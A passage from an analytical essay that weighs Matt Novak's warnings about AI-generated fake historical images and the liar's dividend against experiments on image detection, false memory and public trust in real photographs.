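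People also mistake real photographs for fakes, which is a serious problem for anyone who checks historical pictures. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements by 12,500 players of an online quiz in August 2024. The players got 62% right. Only three of the more than 1,000 pictures had a success rate below 20%, and all three were real photographs from the US National Archives. Only 12.6% of answers were correct for the lowest-scoring one, which showed American troops in Afghanistan in unusual light, with helicopter blades frozen by a fast shutter.

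In the study by Tan and colleagues, people rejected 51.3% of the real receipts, often because of creases or warping that paper receipts naturally have. A list of faults like the one in the McDonald's article can therefore mislead readers who apply it to a picture they already distrust.

All of these participants knew that some of the pictures were AI-generated. The people who saw the McDonald's smoker picture had no such warning, so they were probably less alert, although people on social media can also read the replies and look the picture up.

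The chatbots' failure with the Crowther picture doesn't show that people would fail too. Tan and colleagues tested four AI models on the same pictures and found that their mistakes overlapped only weakly with people's. The models never called a real photo fake, but they caught only 44% of the fakes on average, and 5.9% of those made by Gemini 3 Pro Image. Novak found something similar with ChatGPT and Claude. When a model is this biased towards answering "real", that answer is weak evidence that a photo is genuine, but an answer of "AI" is worth taking seriously.

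*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 19 models with those of adults who had judged the same 198 portraits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, while people in their twenties scored 88.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every fake but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated. About a quarter of the models' answers changed at least once when the researchers repeated the test with different example portraits and their correct labels at the start.

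Novak's tests are good evidence that a single chatbot answer shouldn't settle a case, but they give little indication of how often such answers are wrong. Each test involved one viral picture, and the articles don't give the versions of the chatbots. A chatbot that confidently gets a famous picture wrong also makes a better story than one that gets it right.

The evidence on specialised detectors is similarly uneven. Tan and colleagues tried three, which caught 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the fakes. These were research tools from 2020 to 2023, older than the generators that made the fakes. Roca and colleagues reported a success rate above 95% for a detector their own team at Microsoft was developing. Neither study tested ZeroGPT.

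A group can identify fakes better than one person if somebody in it looks for the source. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a Reddit forum where people judge whether pictures and videos are real. On 285 posts with a known answer, the forum was right 72.3% of the time. It called 55 real items AI and missed 24 AI ones, and over the year it became more likely to call real items AI.

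About 70% of the comments that gave reasons pointed to something visible, such as a hand or a shadow. Only 3.9% mentioned an outside check such as a reverse image search, partly because the forum's rules forbid giving away the answer on posts that test its members. But 20.6% of the forum's automated discussion summaries included that kind of evidence. Elmas suggests that one commenter who finds the source can settle the question for the whole thread.

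## What does Novak warn of, and does the evidence support it?

Novak mainly worries that false pictures distort the record of the past and that people who know how common fakes are will stop believing real pictures. Experiments support both worries to some extent, but less than the viral cases might suggest.

### When a false picture replaces the real one

In Gizmodo's round-up for 2015, Novak discussed the colourised photo of the 1954 car show and asked what happens to history when such a picture pushes the original out of web searches. Novak called posting colourised photos without labelling them "a rather minor sin" compared with @HistoryInPics's other falsehoods, and acknowledged that many colourisers research their choices carefully.

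Something similar has since happened to a painting. 404 Media's *Google Serves AI Slop as Top Result* reports that people who searched Google for the painter Hieronymus Bosch first saw an AI-generated version of *The Garden of Earthly Delights*, displayed larger than the images of the real one. This was only one search, but the painting is famous and Google had plenty of good reproductions to choose from. An obscure photograph with few copies online would presumably be easier to displace.

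By 2026, Novak was also worried about pictures that had no original. In the article on the supposed photo of Welles Crowther, Novak pointed out that roughly 25% of living Americans were born after September 11, 2001, and argued that images spread online shape how people understand that day. Novak thinks fakes distort history even when the events they show really happened.

Novak didn't explain what people would get wrong about Crowther, who did rescue people that day. The most likely mistake is believing that someone photographed him doing it. The argument is stronger for disputed events. In *A16Z Brags That Its AI Is Great for Poisoning the Internet*, Novak (2026) imagined someone releasing "newly uncovered" footage of the plane hitting the Pentagon, or a new angle on the assassination of President Kennedy.

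That article was about a fake video of 1990s schoolchildren predicting how people would use computers. Justine Moore had posted it to show how well the video generator Flux 3 could produce historical footage. She is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in the company that makes Flux. One child in the video predicts that computers will do homework, and Novak had collected similar real predictions, including one from a Kentucky first grader in 1988. Novak considered the video fairly harmless, but it shows that a fake can match the historical evidence closely enough that even a specialist would find nothing wrong with what the children say.

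Historians and others who work with old photographs have similar concerns. Jo Hedwig Teeuwisse, a Dutch historian who debunks false claims online, told the news agency AFP that AI had caused "a tsunami of fake history". The Star's *Fake AI history photos cloud the past*, which carries the AFP report, describes an AI image that supposedly shows the Wright brothers as two blond young men. In photographs from the time, Orville has a moustache and neither brother looks like the men in the AI image.

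Marina Amaral, an artist who colourises photographs, was more worried about events that were poorly documented or never photographed, because people may accept an invented picture as fact. Amaral and Teeuwisse both believed they could still recognise AI images by eye, although Teeuwisse expected that to change.

The clearest example of an invented picture replacing a real one comes from a Facebook page called "90's History", which copied Holocaust victims' names, dates and life stories from the Auschwitz Memorial's posts but replaced the photographs with AI-generated ones. One post was about Léon Gorfinkel, a French Jewish boy whom the Nazis deported to Auschwitz in September 1942 and murdered, and of whom the Memorial had posted a real photograph. According to PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures*, the Memorial called the practice "a dangerous distortion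 of facts". Many commenters wrote "RIP" or "So sad" under the page's posts, apparently without realising that the pictures didn't show the people who had died. Anyone who checked Gorfinkel's biography would have found it correct, which makes the false face more convincing.

The media researcher Roland Meyer said in DW's *Fact check* (2026) that people know pictures of ancient Rome are fictional, but that large numbers of fake images of the Nazi era could displace authentic documents, partly because AI images match what viewers expect. The historian Jürgen Zimmerer added that a picture of one version of an event excludes other versions that are equally possible.

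DW's own fact check of invented footage contains an error that illustrates the problem. It cites an AI video of American soldiers raising the flag on Iwo Jima in 1945 and states that no authentic footage of that moment exists. But the Marine cameraman Bill Genaust stood near the photographer Joe Rosenthal and filmed the flag going up, and his film survives.

### Do false pictures change what people remember?

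Psychologists were studying how doctored photographs affect memory before AI image generators existed. In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed 299 people in Italy either real or doctored photographs of two protests. The researchers had added crowds beside the man who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989, and riot police and a masked demonstrator to a peaceful march in Rome in 2003. People who saw the doctored pictures estimated that the Beijing crowd was larger and remembered the Rome march as more violent. They were also less inclined to take part in future protests.

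In a much larger study, *False Memories of Fabricated Political Events* (2013), Frenda, Knowles and colleagues asked 5,269 participants, recruited through the magazine Slate, about three real political events and one invented one, each with a photograph. About half said they remembered the invented event, and 27% said they had seen it on the news. But because the invented event always came with a photograph, the study can't show how many participants would have "remembered" it from a description alone.

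Written accounts may create false memories more effectively than pictures do. In *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Lies* (2002), Wade, Garry and colleagues gave 20 people a doctored photo of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon. After three interviews in which they tried to recall the ride, half had at least a partial false memory of it. In *Actually, a Picture Is Worth Less Than 45 Words* (2005), Garry and Wade compared a doctored photo with a short written account and found that the written account produced more false memories.

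In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a set of images and later showed them either the same images, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. People who saw videos of the edited versions had 2.05 times as many false recollections as those who saw the unedited images twice, and were somewhat more confident in them.

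These results make Novak's warning plausible, but they mostly concern people's memories of things they had seen or lived through. An American born in 2005 has no memory of September 11 for a fake to alter. Such a person might be easier to mislead because they have no memory to compare the picture with, or might be protected by having seen a lot of real footage at school. None of these experiments followed people for years to see which pictures they kept believing.

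### Why people might stop believing real pictures

Novak's second warning is that people often refuse to believe real pictures because AI could have made them. He argued that this happens because fakes have become much easier to make. In the Crowther article, he wrote that Photoshop came with "a built-in friction", because users needed some talent and had to spend time on each picture. Now anyone can describe a scene and have a realistic picture in seconds.

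Novak conceded in the same article that this "isn't exactly a new problem", and he had described a similar loss of trust before AI image generators were widely available. Gizmodo's 2018 round-up said that people had grown numb to fact-checking. It also suggested that the word "fake" might have lost its meaning, and blamed Trump's attacks on "fake news" for this. A year later, Gizmodo ended its list of the decade's fakes by predicting that the 2020s would "almost certainly be even worse".

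The friction argument also applies to only some of the old fakes. Many of the pictures Novak debunked in the 2010s were mislabelled photos, and writing a false caption takes no talent. Paul Barrett of New York University made a related point about the 2024 US election when he told PolitiFact that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters". Experts also told PolitiFact that the AI-generated claims that got the most attention supported stories people were already telling.

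Some fakes from July 2026 show how little realism matters if the claim is believable. Trump often posts odd AI images of himself, and people had begun making slightly odder ones and passing them off as his. *People Are Generating a Flood of Fake News About Trump* (Novak, 2026) includes a fake image of Trump with Gandhi, Kennedy and Jesus. Trump had just posted a similar picture of himself with Kennedy. Both looked crude by the standards of current image generators, but viewers of the fake only had to believe that Trump had posted it, not that the scene was real.

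Novak admitted that most people wouldn't care about a picture that was "maybe 10% more weird" than the real ones. Novak was more concerned about the number of fakes, and said there were now too many to debunk. X encourages fakes by paying some users for posts that get a lot of engagement.

Novak's examples of people rejecting real pictures vary in quality. In August 2026 he mentioned baseball players who insisted that Babe Ruth, the 1920s star, had never existed, because there was too little film of him. A fair amount of film does exist, but this is a weak example because the players apparently thought that footage was missing, not that AI had made it, and the source was a jokey social media post about one team's pitchers.

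The case of Congressman Ro Khanna is better evidence. Novak says, without giving figures, that many people still didn't believe Khanna's photo was real after Khanna explained the AI edit and posted a version without it. Most people couldn't do as much to defend a photo.

A painting by Claude Monet drew a similar reaction in May 2026. An anonymous artist known as @SHL0MS posted part of a real *Water Lilies* from about 1915, said he had generated it with AI, added X's "Made with AI" label, and asked people to explain why it was worse than a real Monet. Critics complained about the colours and the lack of depth, and one wrote more than 700 words, according to *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The figure in that headline is presumably the number of views, not of people fooled.

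Someone had told the critics that a real painting was AI-generated and asked them to find faults. Even then, the art historian A.V. Marraccini recognised the brushwork of a late Monet, and the painter Kendric Tonn called it "a very credible Monet". The episode is therefore weak evidence that people spontaneously reject real images, but better evidence that falsely calling a picture AI-generated can change how people see it. Someone confronted with an embarrassing photograph would want that effect.

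### Trump's claims that real evidence was AI

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by calling true evidence fake when people know that fakes are common. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term. In *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI*, published in July, Novak (2026) accused Trump of repeatedly trying to gain this advantage.

The most serious case is a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed around 150 people, according to the UN. In an interview that July, a Fox News reporter asked Trump about images of fragments that seemed to come from American Tomahawk missiles. According to the Democracy Now! transcript, Trump agreed that old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the strike, but added that it was "also possible" the images were AI-generated. He also doubted that anyone could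 ever say what had happened.

By then, journalists had checked the evidence. The New York Times had authenticated the fragments, according to Straight Arrow News' *Images show Tomahawk missile likely struck Iran girls’ school, killing nearly 200*. Newsday (2026) reported that a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat identified a Tomahawk in a separate video, and that only the United States was known to have Tomahawks in that war. NPR (2026) matched a video to a building site across the street from the school compound, and noted that AI-generated videos of the war typically don't contain such specific local details.

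Trump had only raised AI as a possibility, so "falsely claimed" is a little strong here. But reporters had published their evidence four months earlier, and he offered none for his suggestion.

Trump was more definite about a BBC documentary, saying in March 2026 that the BBC had put words in his mouth and that the clip was AI-generated. The programme had joined two separate parts of his speech of 6 January 2021, so that he seemed to tell the crowd to walk to the Capitol and "fight like hell" in a single statement. Novak agreed that the edit was arguably misleading, but found no evidence of AI. Trump had said all the words, and the programme had joined them with an ordinary cut. His complaint about the edit was reasonable, but his claim about AI was false.

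In September 2025, Trump contradicted his press office about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. The office had indicated to reporters that the video was real and showed a contractor at work, but Trump said it had "got to be fake" because the windows were heavy and sealed. According to Newsday, he then said that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI". Smith (2025) quotes a similar remark, which Novak used as the subtitle of the list.

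Trump was already making such claims before he returned to office. He blamed AI for clips of himself that Democrats played at a congressional hearing, but Gizmodo confirmed that all 32 were real. In August 2024 he falsely said that a photo of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated, as WUWF's *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally* (2024) explains.

Novak is an open critic of Trump and called him "the most corrupt politician in American history" in the 2019 list. That doesn't make the individual cases wrong, since other news organisations checked several of them. But a list of one politician's false claims can't show whether he makes them more often than other politicians do. Viral cases also aren't a representative sample of what people see, because Novak has no reason to write about an ordinary photo that everyone believes.

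The list also doesn't show whether anyone believed Trump. That requires an experiment.

### Does calling real evidence fake work?

Politicians can gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation, but this probably doesn't work equally well against every kind of evidence. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a made-up response in which the politician called the story misinformation. When participants read about the scandal, this response increased support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence. When they saw the scandal on video, the response had little effect. The false claims didn't reduce general trust in the media.

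This is a problem for Novak's argument, because the cases on the Trump list mostly involve videos and photographs. But the researchers did their experiments before AI tools could easily produce convincing video, so people may be more ready to doubt a video now. They also didn't test still photographs, which are what Novak has mostly debunked.

Other experiments suggest that people can lose trust in real videos without any politician lying to them. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) warned people about deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to think real videos were fake, and didn't help them recognise the fakes.

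That finding supports Novak's second warning, but it also suggests that general warnings not to trust images could make people doubt real photos. Novak gave such a warning in the article on the fake 1990s schoolchildren, telling readers that "we really can't trust our own eyes" a few paragraphs before complaining that people were too sceptical of real photos. Novak's debunkings of particular pictures are probably safer, since they give readers a reason to doubt one picture without casting doubt on the rest.

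### Were photographs ever that trustworthy?

Some scholars think the alarm about AI images relies on an idealised view of photography. In an essay for the American Historical Association (2026), Madalyn Shaw describes photographs as "pieces of provisional evidence", not facts. Shaw's main example is two pictures Paul Trent took at his Oregon farm in 1950, which appear to show a flying saucer. Investigators have studied the shadows, weather and apparent size of the object, and compared the pictures with what the witnesses said, but people still disagree about what the object was.

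Novak's own work supports Shaw's point, since mislabelled photos mislead people without any alteration. But unlike an AI-generated image, a mislabelled photo can become good evidence of past events once its caption is corrected. Novak's correction made the photo of the Dutch motorway picnic good evidence of what people did on car-free Sundays, while no caption could make the Crowther picture evidence of what happened in the South Tower. Shaw, too, warns against understating the threat from AI.

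Westbrook (2026), in *AI Slop's carnival of (im)possibilities*, argues that fears about AI images repeat older fears about new technology. Victorian photographers painted on negatives to slim people's waists, and digital editing caused its own panic. Westbrook suggests that absurd AI images could do some good by teaching people that every picture is made by someone.

This argument is theoretical, and Westbrook doesn't test it on viewers. The article also gives some reason to doubt it, since Westbrook notes that artists around 1930 were making photomontages to expose how easily photographs could mislead, but the public went on treating photographs as reliable. An obviously absurd picture also may not prepare anyone for a plausible one, such as a man smoking in McDonald's.

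Some evidence suggests that people still care whether a picture is real. *This Is the Kind of Video Your Mom Will See* (Novak, 2026) describes an AI video of a baby kissing a "human statue", which spread quickly on X until users added a note that it was AI. Novak says traffic then "tanked", and concludes that such a video "just doesn't work unless it's real". This is only one video, and Novak gives no numbers, but people who had stopped believing anything would have had no reason to lose interest.
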